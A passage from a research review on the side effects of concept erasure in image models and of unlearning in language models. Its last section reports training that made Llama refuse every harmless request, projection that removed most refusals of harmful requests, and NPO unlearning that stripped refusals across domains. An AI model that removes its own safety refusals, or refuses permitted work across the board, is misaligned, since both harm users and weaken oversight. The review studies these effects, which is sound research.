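| SAFREE | Projects the prompt away from the target during use | 91.4 | 64.7 |
| SAeUron | Switches off a sparse autoencoder feature | 78.4 | 59.0 |
| SLD | Steers the denoising away from the target | 99.6 | 58.8 |
| SalUn | Retrains the weights most sensitive to the target | 93.7 | 58.4 |
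| RECE | Edits attention matrices repeatedly against recovered text vectors | 99.4 | 56.1 |
| STEREO | Suppresses the subspace of recovered text vectors | 98.5 | 18.0 |

STEREO's erasure score here is the average of its five separate results; the paper's summary lists 99.8. The SAeUron figures exclude castle, which its published features do not cover.

No method averages both above 90 for erasure and above 80 for preserving neighbouring concepts. Models edited with the gentler methods can also still produce the target from indirect prompts. When prompts only hinted at the target, it still appeared in 24.5% of pictures after SEOT, compared with 3.5% after STEREO and 0.5% after SLD. Unrelated concepts mostly survive, with preservation above 85% for every method except STEREO. The damage is therefore concentrated among related concepts, much as modular pleiotropy affects related traits.

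Methods with nearly equal erasure differ widely in how much they damage other concepts. CPE, AdvUnlearn, SLD, RECE and STEREO all score above 98 for erasure, but their scores for neighbours range from 71.9 down to 18.0. CPE beats SAeUron on both scores. Overlap in the original model cannot explain these differences, because all the methods start from the same model. Most of STEREO's damage must come from the method itself, like the damage a deletion does to a neighbouring gene. Vertical damage can be at most the damage that the best methods have in common, and CPE still loses more than a quarter of the neighbours.

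A better method or better settings might reduce that further. Wang and colleagues ran each method with only one configuration, so they have one point per method rather than a trade-off curve. They ran UCE without its list of concepts to preserve and SLD at its strongest preset.

On some single targets, methods exceeded both thresholds, 90 for erasure and 80 for neighbour preservation. On castle, SEOT scored 98.0 for erasure and 98.2 for neighbours, and AdvUnlearn scored 100 and 83.1. ESD scored 97.9 and 81.3 on snake, one of five targets that Wang and colleagues added later and tested with four methods. Castle and snake have the lowest $\hat\kappa$ of the ten targets, which supports using $\hat\kappa$ to predict which concepts are easy to erase, but the relation is loose. Across the five added targets, neighbour preservation averaged over the four methods fell only from 65.0% for snake to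 58.8% for car, while $\hat\kappa$ rose from 0.37 to 0.83. In the original five, ESD preserved neighbours best for dog, which has the highest $\hat\kappa$.

Wang and colleagues also tested ESD on two newer models. On SDXL, neighbour preservation fell as $\hat\kappa$ rose, from 90.9% for cat to 85.0% for castle and 77.1% for dog, but three concepts and one method are limited evidence. Cat and castle pass both thresholds on SDXL with $\hat\kappa$ values of 0.65 and 0.72, while in Stable Diffusion 1.4 no reported result passes both for a target with a $\hat\kappa$ of 0.52 or more. Values of $\hat\kappa$ can't be compared between models, so a developer would have to work out what counts as high for each new model.

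FLUX lacks a separate cross-attention block, so $\kappa$ had to be estimated another way. This substitute estimate was near 1 for every pair of concepts, even airplanes and teapots, so the link between $\kappa$ and damage remains untested in FLUX. ESD severely damaged neighbouring concepts, preserving only 35.6% to 40.5% of them, but preserved at least 95% of unrelated ones. The same estimator showed no overlap for these targets in FLUX's main text encoder, so related concepts can be damaged even when their text vectors are far apart. It is unclear whether FLUX is more fragile than the older models, because ESD was run with different learning rates, step counts and layers on each.

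### Changing the entanglement and keeping the data

Comparing dogs with castles cannot show that entanglement causes damage, because they differ in many ways besides overlap, such as how many named varieties they have. Wybitul and colleagues therefore kept the topic, the data and the unlearning methods the same and varied the model. They trained six language models of 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia, with biology as the forget set, and used Selective Gradient Masking to separate biology from other knowledge to different degrees.

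In every layer, the procedure reserves a small part of the network for biology: one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. It then treats training texts in three ways:

- On biology articles, the whole network makes its predictions, but only the reserved part learns from the errors.
- On a random 10% of the other articles, the procedure switches the reserved part off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
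- On the remaining 90%, training is normal and every weight can change.

Other researchers developed this procedure to remove knowledge by deleting the reserved part after training. Wybitul and colleagues trained six models without deleting anything. They used the procedure for the last 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the training steps, depending on the model, and ordinary training before that.

To check that the models differed as intended, the researchers averaged each text's final-layer activations into one vector and compared the vectors for biology with those for other topics. By all three measures they used, more masking separated biology further from the other topics. The largest change came between 40% and 60% masking, so the six models form a more entangled group and a less entangled one. As a control, the researchers compared general topics with subjects close to biology, such as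 medicine and chemistry. These also moved apart, but only a quarter to a third as much.

They then applied three unlearning methods to each model. Two were weighted gradient ascent, which raises the loss on biology text, and RMU, which pushes activations on biology text towards a random vector. The third, weight divergence regularization, minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDR}} = \mathrm{CE}(\text{retain}) - \lambda\sqrt{\frac{1}{|\theta|}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_{0,i})^2}$$

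where $\theta_0$ are the weights before unlearning and $|\theta|$ is their number. It trains on the retain set while pushing the weights away from where they started. The formula never mentions biology, so the model loses whatever the retain data do not protect.

Wybitul and colleagues compared the models at the point where the loss on biology text had risen by 0.4. With gradient ascent and RMU, the loss on retained text rose about four times as much in the model with no masking as in the most separated models. With weight divergence, it rose about 1.3 times as much. The result is clearest for gradient ascent, where the six models split into the same two groups as before. For weight divergence, the differences are within the range of error. RMU did little harm to retained text in any model, so the differences are small in absolute terms, and the model with 20% masking did about as well as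 the most separated ones.

Subjects close to biology are a harder test because none of the methods trains on them during unlearning. For medicine, chemistry and earth science, gradient ascent again did about four times less damage in the separated models. The models ranked the same way under weight divergence, though the error ranges overlapped, and there was no clear ranking under RMU.

This is better evidence of cause than a comparison between concepts. The data, architecture and unlearning methods were the same throughout, so something that masking changed inside the models must have reduced the damage. Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that reduced entanglement may not be the only cause. Masking also concentrates biology in a small part of the network, and knowledge stored in few places may be easier to remove cleanly. It also trains the rest of the network on other topics with that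 part switched off. This is similar to the damage that unlearning causes, so the separated models might withstand unlearning better even if their topics overlapped as much as before. One test would be to train a model with random parts of the network switched off during training, without treating biology differently, and measure how much of the fourfold difference remains.

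## Damage measured in image models

Wang and colleagues tested whether a model could still draw neighbouring concepts and unrelated objects after a concept was erased. Other benchmarks cover more kinds of relation between concepts, and some check whether the model can still combine objects, colours and positions as a prompt asks. These tests have found loss of neighbouring concepts, weaker composition and misplaced attributes. Structure shared between concepts explains much of the loss of neighbours, and imprecise training explains most of the weaker composition. It is still unclear why attributes move to the wrong object.

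### Lost neighbours

*Erasing More Than Intended?* (Amara, Humayun and colleagues, 2025) introduced EraseBench, which covers over 100 concepts and four kinds of relation between the concept to be erased (the target) and its neighbours. A neighbour may look like the target (cat and tiger), be an artist with a similar style (Van Gogh and Cézanne), belong to the same broader category (goldfish and guppy), or form a familiar pair with it (lock and key). Amara and colleagues erased each target from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with five methods and generated ten images for each of at least ten prompts per concept. They classified the images with CLIP, a model that scores how well an image matches a text.

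Receler adds small trained layers after each cross-attention layer. MACE recalculates the cross-attention weights and trains a small add-on for each target. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which CLIP recognised the concept named in the prompt.

| Model | Target objects | Similar objects | Similar artists | Paired concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 86.5 | 85.0 | 69.0 | 88.5 |
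| UCE | 41.8 | 82.7 | 61.0 | 86.1 |
| ESD | 24.5 | 65.9 | 40.3 | 70.6 |
| MACE | 15.6 | 66.4 | 49.2 | 70.7 |
| AdvUnlearn | 8.7 | 64.3 | 27.4 | 64.6 |
| Receler | 8.1 | 65.4 | 22.8 | 57.5 |

After each of the five methods erased cats, CLIP still recognised every picture of a hot air balloon or a house. But Receler cut recognition of lynxes from 94% to 12% and of tigers from 100% to 27%. General damage to the model can't explain this selective loss, so cats and their relatives probably share some of the structure that Receler changed.

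The erasure method also affects which related concepts are damaged. When AdvUnlearn erased goats, recognition of sheep fell only from 99% to 95%, but recognition of ibexes fell from 46% to 14%. Receler reduced recognition of sheep to 28% but left ibexes at 45%. If the damage depended only on how concepts overlap in the original model, both methods should have harmed the same animals.

When Amara and colleagues erased cats but added two neighbouring concepts, tigers and panthers, to the retain set, the neighbours' pictures improved, but cats gradually reappeared. This is what we would expect if the concepts share structure, though they show it only with example pictures. They also found that erasing a target together with its synonyms left fewer distortions in related pictures than erasing the target alone (78.3 versus 71.9, where higher is better), which is harder to explain by overlap.

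Erasing a concept can damage related concepts that look different from it. Erasing the concept of locks reduced recognition of keys from 98% to between 30% and 83%, depending on the method. Locks and keys have little visible in common, so the link may come from captions that mention them together.

In *EMMA*, Wei, Nakashima and Garcia (2025) tested five erasure methods on 206 concepts, including objects, celebrities, art styles and logos, using 13 metrics. They compared neighbours of the erased concept with randomly chosen concepts from the same domain. For objects, the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 drew both groups equally well, scoring about 94%. After erasure with UCE, random objects scored 93.4% and neighbours 86.0%. The scores were 91.6% and 79.4% with MACE, and 87.8% and 74.6% with ESD.

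A fourth method, Forget-Me-Not, shows that imprecise training can damage other concepts even when it fails to erase the target. When Wei and colleagues ran it on Stable Diffusion 2.1, the target object still appeared in 94% of pictures whose prompts named it. But the rate for random objects fell from 92.9% to 75.0%, further than the rate for neighbours, which fell to 80.3%.

Removal was also less complete when prompts described the target instead of naming it. After removal with MACE, target objects appeared in 1.4% of images when the prompt named them and in 29.5% when it described them at length. The original model produced them in 94.3% and 76.8% of images, respectively.

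### Parents, children and attributes

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, built the Side Effect Evaluation benchmark from 79 everyday objects in 11 categories. Each prompt names an object and can specify its size, colour and material, with three options for each. Since a prompt can leave out any of these attributes, there are $4^3 = 64$ prompts per object and 5,056 in all. They applied six erasure methods to Stable Diffusion 1.4, generated four pictures per prompt, and checked the results with CLIP and three models that answer questions about images.

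When the target was "cup", the four methods with published figures cut recognition of cups from 92% to about 10% or less, but they also cut recognition of wine glasses from 91% to between 41% and 47%. Across all targets, average accuracy on everything outside the erased concept fell from 92% to 67% with UCE and to between 53% and 58% with the other five methods. Accuracy fell more for concepts closer to the target.

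Erasing a category often left its members intact. In eight of the 11 categories, including vehicles, animals and food, prompts for members of the erased category still produced that category in 79% to 97% of pictures. In the other three, the range was 57% to 82%. Erasing a specific variant could also damage a similar concept. In the example that Saha and colleagues show, every model failed to draw a blue chair after "blue couch" was erased.

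These results are hard to reconcile with those of Wei and colleagues, who used the same 79 objects and base model but found that random objects mostly survived. One difference is that 63 of Saha and colleagues' 64 prompts per object include at least one attribute, so their lower scores may partly reflect a lost ability to combine objects with attributes rather than a loss of the objects themselves.

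### Weaker composition

Composition means combining the requested objects, properties, positions and numbers correctly. *Erasure or Erosion?* (Komaei Koma, Kasaei and colleagues, 2026) measured it after each of 17 variants of erasure methods had removed nudity from Stable Diffusion 1.4. A typical test prompt, "a green banana and a brown dog", is unrelated to nudity but requires the model to give each object the right colour, a skill known as attribute binding.

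The table shows ten of the variants. Composition is the relative change in the average score on T2I-CompBench++, a test suite with eight categories. The neutral prompts column gives the relative change in how well the pictures match rewritten versions of the nudity prompts, such as "a man" instead of "a naked man". FID measures overall image quality, and lower is better.

| Method | Nudity removed (%) | Composition (%) | Neutral prompts (%) | FID |
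|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0 | – | – | 17.87 |
| SPM | 59.0 | +0.4 | −2.9 | 18.04 |
| UCE | 93.5 | +1.2 | −1.8 | 18.24 |
| ACE | 99.5 | 0.0 | −14.7 | 18.34 |
| ResAlign-u | 100 | −2.8 | −11.4 | 18.49 |
| ESD | 93.0 | −10.5 | −9.2 | 17.96 |
| MACE | 89.5 | −16.6 | −36.6 | 18.82 |
| AdvUnlearn | 100 | −36.6 | −64.5 | 18.48 |
| SalUn | 100 | −48.2 | −74.4 | 22.97 |
| Scissorhands | 100 | −63.2 | −80.6 | 49.49 |
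| EraseDiff | 100 | −83.7 | −92.7 | 73.11 |

Some methods erase nudity with little or no damage to composition, although Komaei Koma and colleagues describe a consistent trade-off between erasing one and preserving the other. They report that ACE removed 99.5% of nudity with no average loss of composition, and ResAlign-u removed all of it with a loss of 2.8%. MACE removed less nudity than either and damaged composition much more. The large losses must therefore come mainly from how the methods change the weights. *TILDE* (2026) suggests that this happens because common erasure objectives don't specify what the edited model should draw for harmless prompts, so what survives depends on the update rule.

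Some losses don't show in the averages. ACE's score for object positions fell by 31% and UCE's by 22%, but gains in shape and texture offset these losses. Position was the most fragile skill overall, with a median change of −31% across all 17 variants, compared with −15% for colour and −5% for counting. Komaei Koma and colleagues report a mean change of −23% for counting, but most of that comes from a few methods that wrecked the model.

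Even ACE and ResAlign-u reduced performance on neutral prompts, which suggests that "a man" and "a naked man" share structure in the model that these methods changed. UCE lost only 1.8% on neutral prompts while removing 93.5% of nudity, so most of that damage may also be avoidable.

The damage may also depend on the target or the settings. When Wang and colleagues used SalUn to erase objects, the model kept about 90% of its ability to draw unrelated ones. When Komaei Koma and colleagues used it to remove nudity, the model's success rate at drawing a single object fell from 92.5% to 32.8%. Nudity may be harder to isolate than an object such as a horse because people appear in so many pictures, or the settings used to remove it may have been too aggressive.

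### Misplaced attributes

Attribute leakage occurs when a property meant for one object appears on another. To measure it, Saha and colleagues gave the target an attribute, named a second object without one, and checked whether the second object had acquired the target's attribute.

In one example, "couch" was erased and the model was prompted for a large couch and a donut. The figures below come from Qwen2.5-VL, one of the models that answered questions about the pictures.

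| Model | Large couch (%) | Large donut (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4 | 32.1 |
| UCE | 65.6 | 75.5 |
| RECE | 58.8 | 80.0 |
| MACE | 63.1 | 81.0 |
| SPM | 67.5 | 84.3 |

With UCE, the two percentages add up to 141, so at least 41% of the pictures contained both a large couch and a large donut. The corresponding minimum for the original model is 24%. The simplest explanation, that the couch disappears and "large" attaches to the only object left, therefore can't account for every case.

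Across all targets, CLIP detected the attribute on the wrong object in 35% of the original model's pictures, 52% with UCE and 57% to 61% with the other five methods. Erasure increased this leakage more for colour, from 20% to between 46% and 50%, than for size, from 55% to between 67% and 76%. Saha and colleagues say that size leaks most, and it does have the highest rates after erasure.

The original model's 35% shows that erasure worsens an existing weakness. Wang and colleagues note that the text encoders of image models often treat a prompt as a bag of words, encoding the words but not which ones belong together. Imprecise training can't be the only cause of the increase, because UCE and RECE calculate their edits without training and still cause leakage. More thorough removal also didn't consistently bring more leakage. RECE removed the most and had the second-lowest leakage, while SPM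 removed the least and had the highest.

A useful control would be to give the unedited model the same prompts with the target's name replaced by a vague word such as "art". If "large" moved to the donut just as often, the cause would be the loss of a clear noun for the adjective to describe, not damage to the model's ability to bind attributes.

Saha and colleagues also examined attention maps, which show how strongly each part of the picture responds to a given word. In the example of the couch and the donut, the response to "large" shifted from the couch to the donut. Erasure also reversed the usual pattern for the target's own name. In an unedited model, attention to "couch" is concentrated on the couch if there is one and spreads across the picture if there isn't. After erasure, attention to the word scatters into the background if a couch still appears and stays concentrated if the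 erasure works.

Saha and colleagues don't establish why. The surviving couches may come from other words and from the self-attention layers, so the word "couch" no longer determines where they go. When erasure succeeds, the word may instead guide whatever replaces the couch. Researchers could test the first idea by blocking attention to "couch" in the failed cases and checking whether the couch still appears.

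### What the scores miss

FID, the most common measure of overall image quality, can hide severe local damage. It uses a vision network to turn every picture into a vector, then compares the mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$ of the generated pictures' vectors with those of a reference set:

$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_1-\mu_2\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_1+\Sigma_2-2(\Sigma_1\Sigma_2)^{1/2}\right)$$

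FID ignores the prompts, so a model that draws a convincing cow when asked for a donkey may score no worse. AdvUnlearn's FID rose only from 17.87 to 18.48, while its composition score fell by more than a third. In the object tests of Wei and colleagues, ESD's FID improved from 42.85 to 34.81, although its success rate on neighbouring concepts fell by 20 percentage points.

Recognition scores can miss visible distortions, because a badly drawn tiger may still count as a tiger. UCE hardly changed how often CLIP recognised similar objects. But after UCE erased cats, the score for related pictures fell from 87.7 to 72.4 on a separate scale for visible distortions, where higher is better. In a study by Amara and colleagues, eleven people compared 50 pairs of pictures and also generally preferred the original model's versions to UCE's.

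The classifiers make mistakes. *Rethinking Machine Unlearning in Image Generation Models* (2025) tested several on pictures with known content. NudeNet, a widely used nudity detector, found only 57% of the generated nude pictures, though it almost never raised a false alarm. At those error rates, if it flags 5% of an edited model's output, more than 8% contains nudity. Another detector, Q16, found fewer than 6%of the nude pictures. An object classifier recognised 98% of parachutes in photographs from its own test data but only 70% in generated images.

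CLIP did much better on objects, with about 99% accuracy on generated churches and parachutes. But it only had to tell them from birds, and animals that look alike are harder to tell apart. In the EraseBench results, CLIP recognised just 37% of the original model's goats. It also recognised more seals after three of the five methods were used to erase them (67% to 74%, up from 53%).

Many researchers now check images with models that can answer questions about them, which *Locality-Aware Continual Unlearning for Diffusion Models* (2025) calls standard practice. The four checkers that Saha and colleagues used mostly agreed to within a few percentage points, but they may make the same mistakes. They gave the original Stable Diffusion 1.4 about 92% on prompts with up to three attributes. The original Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored only 71% for colour on GenEval, the other composition test that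 Komaei Koma and colleagues used. The checkers may therefore have accepted images with wrong attributes, which would make the disagreement with Wei and colleagues harder to explain.

Benchmark results also differ for individual methods. *Localized Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via High-Level Representation Misdirection* (2026) finds that ESD preserves other concepts well when the target is a style but poorly when it is an object. Wei and colleagues found that ESD caused heavy damage among styles, with success on randomly chosen styles falling from 67.5% to 31.3%. The two studies may have used different variants or settings of ESD.

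Some side effects go unnoticed because few studies look for them. Wei and colleagues checked whether removing concepts made pictures of "a person" more like pictures of men or of white people. Removal with ESD raised their measure of gender bias from 0.005 to between 0.007 and 0.014. They conclude that ESD also amplified ethnic bias, but in their table its ethnicity scores are no higher than the original model's.

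### Newer models

Most of this evidence comes from Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022. In *eval-unlearn*, Mansi, Raghavan and colleagues (2026) present software for comparing erasure techniques that still uses version 1.4 as the base for nearly all of its twelve methods, and they list SDXL as future work. Saha and colleagues repeated their tests on versions 1.5 and 2.1 and found almost the same damage, but those models are closely related to 1.4.

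*Robust Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Models via Simulating Brain Functional Localization* (2026) includes results for Stable Diffusion 3. The unedited model had a CLIP score, which measures how well images match their prompts, of 25.4. ConceptPrune scored 97.8% on erasure, but the CLIP score fell to about 15.2. SalUn scored 92.8% on erasure, with a CLIP score of 25.8. Erasure can therefore cause severe general damage in a newer model, but it doesn't always. In the same study, SAeUron erased its targets completely from Stable Diffusion 1.4, but the CLIP score fell from 25.8 to 14.1. Wang and colleagues had measured only 78% erasure for SAeUron on that model, which also suggests that settings or targets matter as much as the method.

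Wang and colleagues found that ESD also damages neighbouring concepts in FLUX, but all the composition and leakage figures above come from Stable Diffusion 2.1 or earlier. If leakage comes from how the older text encoders handle word order, it could be much weaker in FLUX, which uses a different main encoder.

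## Damage measured in language models

Researchers measure damage to language models mainly by how well a model predicts existing text and how many test questions it answers correctly. After unlearning, these two measures often give conflicting results, and both can fail to detect changes in behaviour, such as the model starting to refuse harmless requests.

### Perplexity before and after unlearning

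Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text. For a text of $T$ tokens, it is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

A perplexity of 10 means that a model's predictions are, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens. The perplexity ratio is the perplexity after unlearning divided by the perplexity before, so a ratio of 1 means no change.

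Suppose a model gives the three tokens of a short text probabilities of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1. Their product is 0.01, and the perplexity is $0.01^{-1/3} \approx 4.6$. If unlearning halves all three probabilities, the product falls to 0.00125 and the perplexity rises to about 9.3, a ratio of 2. The ratio would also be 2 if only the third probability fell, from 0.1 to 0.0125. The same perplexity ratio can therefore result whether a model has become slightly worse at everything or has lost a single fact.

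### How damage spreads from the forget set

In *PreUnlearn*, Su, Shah and Le (2026) used the perplexity ratio to measure how far damage spread beyond the forgotten text. They sorted Wikipedia passages from the WikiText-103 collection into ten clusters by topic and drew ten forget sets of 50 passages from each cluster. They then made two open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, unlearn each of the 100 sets separately.

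They compared three methods. The first was gradient ascent without a retain term. Negative preference optimization (NPO) treats the forgotten passages as answers to avoid, and minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(x)}{p_{\theta_0}(x)}\right)^{\beta}\right)\right]$$

where $\theta_0$ are the original weights and $\beta$ is a constant. Once a passage has become much less probable than it was, the fraction is close to zero and the push fades, so NPO is less likely than gradient ascent to wreck the model. The third method, UNDIAL, trains the model to imitate its own original predictions with the correct token's score lowered.

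The table shows the results for Llama with gradient ascent. In the quiz, the model answers multiple-choice questions based on the passages without seeing the passages.

| Passages tested | Perplexity ratio | Quiz accuracy before (%) | Quiz accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten | 5.20 | 61.4 | 52.1 |
| Same domain | 3.80 | 57.9 | 54.3 |
| Other domains | 2.42 | 59.0 | 56.2 |

Average damage fell with distance from the forget set for every combination of model and method, but it never reached zero. Measured by the logarithms of the ratios in the table, damage to passages from the same domain was about 81% of the damage to the forgotten passages, and damage to passages from other domains was 54%. Gradient ascent did the most damage, with a perplexity ratio of 12.85 on the forgotten passages in Qwen. NPO and UNDIAL raised perplexity on the forgotten passages by only 5% to 65%, so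 they did less damage to other text partly because they caused less forgetting.

Measured by perplexity, the rest of the domain fared almost as badly as the forgotten passages, but quiz accuracy there fell by only 3.6 points, little more than in unrelated domains. The model also still answered 52.1% of questions about the forgotten passages correctly, only a small loss despite a fivefold rise in perplexity. Su and colleagues ran the quiz for only one model and one method, so it is unclear how general this gap is.

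### Predicting the damage in advance

Su and colleagues also tried to predict the damage before any unlearning. For a forget set $f$ and an evaluation set $e$, they predicted

$$\frac{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_e^{\text{before}}\right)}{\log\left(\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{after}}/\mathrm{PPL}_f^{\text{before}}\right)}$$

A value of 0 means no damage on the evaluation set, and 1 means as much damage as on the forget set. The predictors used 80 features of the texts, such as length and word variety, without access to the unlearned models.

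The most useful feature for predicting damage was the distance between the two sets' average embeddings, which are vectors that a separate small model computes to represent a text's meaning. Damage was greater when the sets were closer together. Forget sets with longer and more similar passages also tended to cause more damage. On a domain left out of training, the best predictor for each model and method explained between 58% and 89% of the variation in damage.

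It is less clear how well the predictors rank forget sets by risk. For UNDIAL on Llama, the rank correlation is 0.59 in one comparison and at least 0.86 in another that appears to be the same test. Su and colleagues also report that damage varied 2.15-fold between forget sets, but they give the same figure for the difference between forgotten passages and other domains (5.20/2.42), so one may be a mistake.

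These results agree with Wang and colleagues' finding that erasing a concept from an image model mostly harms related concepts. But the embeddings come from a separate model, so they measure how similar the subjects are, not shared structure inside the model being edited. Wybitul and colleagues changed the entanglement while keeping the data the same, so their experiment is better evidence about the cause.

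### Four kinds of outcome

Ataee and Triantafillou (2026), in *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE*, classify unlearned models by how they have changed internally. For each weight $\theta_i$, they calculate how sensitive the model's loss on a set of texts $C$ is to that weight:

$$\hat F_i(C;\theta) = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{x \in C}\left(\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x;\theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right)^2$$

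This is an approximation to a quantity called the Fisher information. The shift $\Delta$ is the size of the change in the whole list of sensitivities, as a percentage of its original size:

$$\Delta(C) = 100 \cdot \frac{\|\hat F(C;\theta)-\hat F(C;\theta')\|}{\|\hat F(C;\theta)\|}$$

where $\theta'$ are the weights after unlearning. They measure the shift on the forget set ($\Delta_F$), on neighbouring text from the same field that the model should retain ($\Delta_A$), and on general Wikipedia text ($\Delta_G$). They then apply four rules in order:

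1. If every shift is below 1.5%, unlearning had no effect (a "no-op").
2. If $\Delta_G$ is above 1% and at least 0.75 times the larger of $\Delta_F$ and $\Delta_A$, the change is globally destructive.
3. If $\Delta_A$ is smaller than $\Delta_F$, the change is partly localised.
4. Otherwise, the change is mostly collateral.

The threshold of 0.75 comes from the data. Among 65 runs with a measurable effect, none had a ratio between 0.66 and 0.85, so any threshold in that gap would sort the runs into the same classes.

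Ataee and Triantafillou used twelve methods to remove hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from four models, which gave 48 unlearned models.

| Original model | No effect | Partly localised | Mostly collateral | Globally destructive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 3 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Total | 12 | 4 | 19 | 13 |

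Even the four partly localised results are weak. In three of them, the error ranges for the forget set and the neighbouring text overlap. For example, RMU, the random-vector method, shifted Llama-3.1-8B by 7.05% (±0.32) on the forget set and 6.04% (±1.19) on neighbouring text. In the fourth, the average shift on the forget set was only 1.45%.

The class depends on the model and the target as well as the method. RMU's effect was partly localised on both Llama models and mostly collateral on Zephyr, while on Qwen it had no effect. When NPO targeted hazardous knowledge in Llama-3.1-8B, its effect was mostly collateral, with a shift of 6.1% on the forget set and 12.2% on neighbouring text. When it targeted books that the same model had learned during fine-tuning, the shift was 13.3% on the forget set and 0.03% on neighbouring text. Ataee and Triantafillou suggest that fine-tuning stores knowledge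 in a narrower region than the original training does, which would make it easier to remove cleanly.

Two other tests produced almost no localised changes. In the first, which targeted invented biographies, 29 of 36 unlearned models showed no effect. In the second, which targeted news articles, 27 of 36 showed no effect, and unlearning was globally destructive in the other nine.

### When the measures disagree

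A model may keep most of an ability despite a large internal shift. Direct preference optimization (DPO), a relative of NPO, shifted Llama-3.1-8B internally by 17.8% on neighbouring text, but accuracy on questions about virology, college biology and computer security fell by only 6.6% of its original value. Across the twelve methods, Ataee and Triantafillou found almost no correlation (−0.13) between how selective the removal looked internally and how selective it looked in question accuracy. They used only 40 questions per subject, so noise may explain part of the disagreement.

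A model can also be damaged when the measured shift is small. After SPUL, which trains an added prompt, was used to make the two Llama models unlearn news articles, both counted as unaffected even though their perplexity on general Wikipedia text had risen more than twentyfold.

DPO raised perplexity on neighbouring text by a factor of about $10^{28}$, so the model gave almost no probability to ordinary writing about biology and computing. It still answered most of the quiz questions correctly. Multiple-choice tests may therefore miss severe damage to a model's ability to write about a subject.

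Ko, Just and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Knowledge Holes in Unlearned LLMs*, tested this ability with open-ended questions. They had a language model write harmless questions about keywords from the forget set, and removed any question whose answer was in the forget set. Another language model graded the models' answers from 1 to 10. A score of 1 usually meant gibberish or an incomplete answer, and the original models never scored 1 on these questions.

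| Method | MMLU before (%) | MMLU after (%) | Neighbouring questions scored 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 58.5 | 57.4 | 45.7 |
| NPO with a retain term | 53.5 | 53.6 | 31.7 |
| Gradient ascent with a retain term | 53.5 | 51.6 | 75.2 |
| LLMU (gradient ascent, a retain term and random answers) | 53.5 | 51.2 | 38.5 |

All four methods did little harm as measured by MMLU, a general test of academic subjects. But after unlearning with RMU, the model could not coherently explain how virology relates to other sciences.

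Ko and colleagues also trained a language model to write questions that the unlearned models would answer badly. After RMU, the unlearned model's answers got the lowest score on 98.7% of the questions found this way. The search kept only questions that the unlearned model had already failed, so this figure is not a failure rate for ordinary questions. The original model's answers to the same questions averaged 7.7 out of 10, which shows that RMU left many gaps that the usual tests miss. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models (2026)* describes similar gaps in models that take both images and text.

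### Changes in behaviour

Unlearning can also add or strengthen a behaviour. In *Beyond Forgetting*, Dang and colleagues replaced RMU's random vector with a direction for a chosen concept, such as refusal. For a text $x_F$ from the forget set, training moves the activation towards

$$h_{\text{frozen}}(x_F) + c\,w$$

where $h_{\text{frozen}}$ is the original model's activation, $w$ is the concept's direction and $c$ sets the strength. A retain term keeps activations on Wikipedia text the same. The forget set contains only hazardous biology and cybersecurity texts, but the models' behaviour changed on unrelated tasks too.

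| Model and behaviour (%) | Original | Random direction | Concept direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B: harmless requests refused | 3.8 | 4.8 | 100.0 |
| Zephyr-7B: harmless requests refused | 8.6 | 9.6 | 37.5 |
| Zephyr-7B: negative reviews labelled positive | 13.3 | 16.8 | 44.9 |
| Mistral-7B: negative reviews labelled positive | 3.7 | 5.6 | 32.5 |
| Zephyr-7B: truthful answer chosen | 39.0 | 38.4 | 44.9 |
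| Mistral-7B: truthful answer chosen | 28.2 | 28.6 | 34.1 |

Training can also remove a behaviour by projecting the concept's direction out of the activations on the forget set. Removing the refusal direction this way cut Llama-3-8B's refusals of harmful requests from 98.1% to 1.9%.

The Llama model that refused every harmless request scored 62.5% on MMLU, compared with 63.8% before. A developer who checked only MMLU would have concluded that the model was nearly unharmed.

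The spread may occur because training finds a weight change that adds the concept's direction for many kinds of text. The retain set would prevent this only for text similar to Wikipedia articles, not for requests or reviews. Dang and colleagues found that adding the direction while the model runs, without training, also changes truthfulness but doesn't selectively remove hazardous knowledge. The new behaviour therefore seems to come from the direction itself, while the forgetting depends on training.

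Random directions usually had little effect on these behaviours, but in one run with a random direction, Mistral-7B failed to give a valid label for 93.2% of positive reviews. Chosen directions also had unintended effects. A direction for naming a country's capital raised Zephyr's accuracy on that task from 24.6% to 69.0% without instructions, but a direction for naming a person's language cut it to 0.7%.

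Dang and colleagues chose which behaviours to change, so their results show that unlearning can change those behaviours, but not how often it does so by accident. Mushtaq, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025), in *From Narrow Unlearning to Emergent Misalignment*, looked for unplanned changes. They used NPO to make models stop refusing requests in one domain, either safety or cybersecurity, and then measured refusals in seven domains.

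When Mushtaq and colleagues targeted safety in Mistral-7B, safety refusals fell from 94% to 37%, but refusals also fell from 67% to 10% for cybersecurity and from 96.5% to 39.5% for bias. Targeting cybersecurity had a narrower effect. Safety refusals fell from 94% to 64%, and bias refusals hardly changed. The difference between the two targets was similar in Qwen2.5-7B. Targeting safety in Qwen also had a useful side effect, reducing refusals of harmless requests that merely sounded dangerous from 51.5% to 10.5%.

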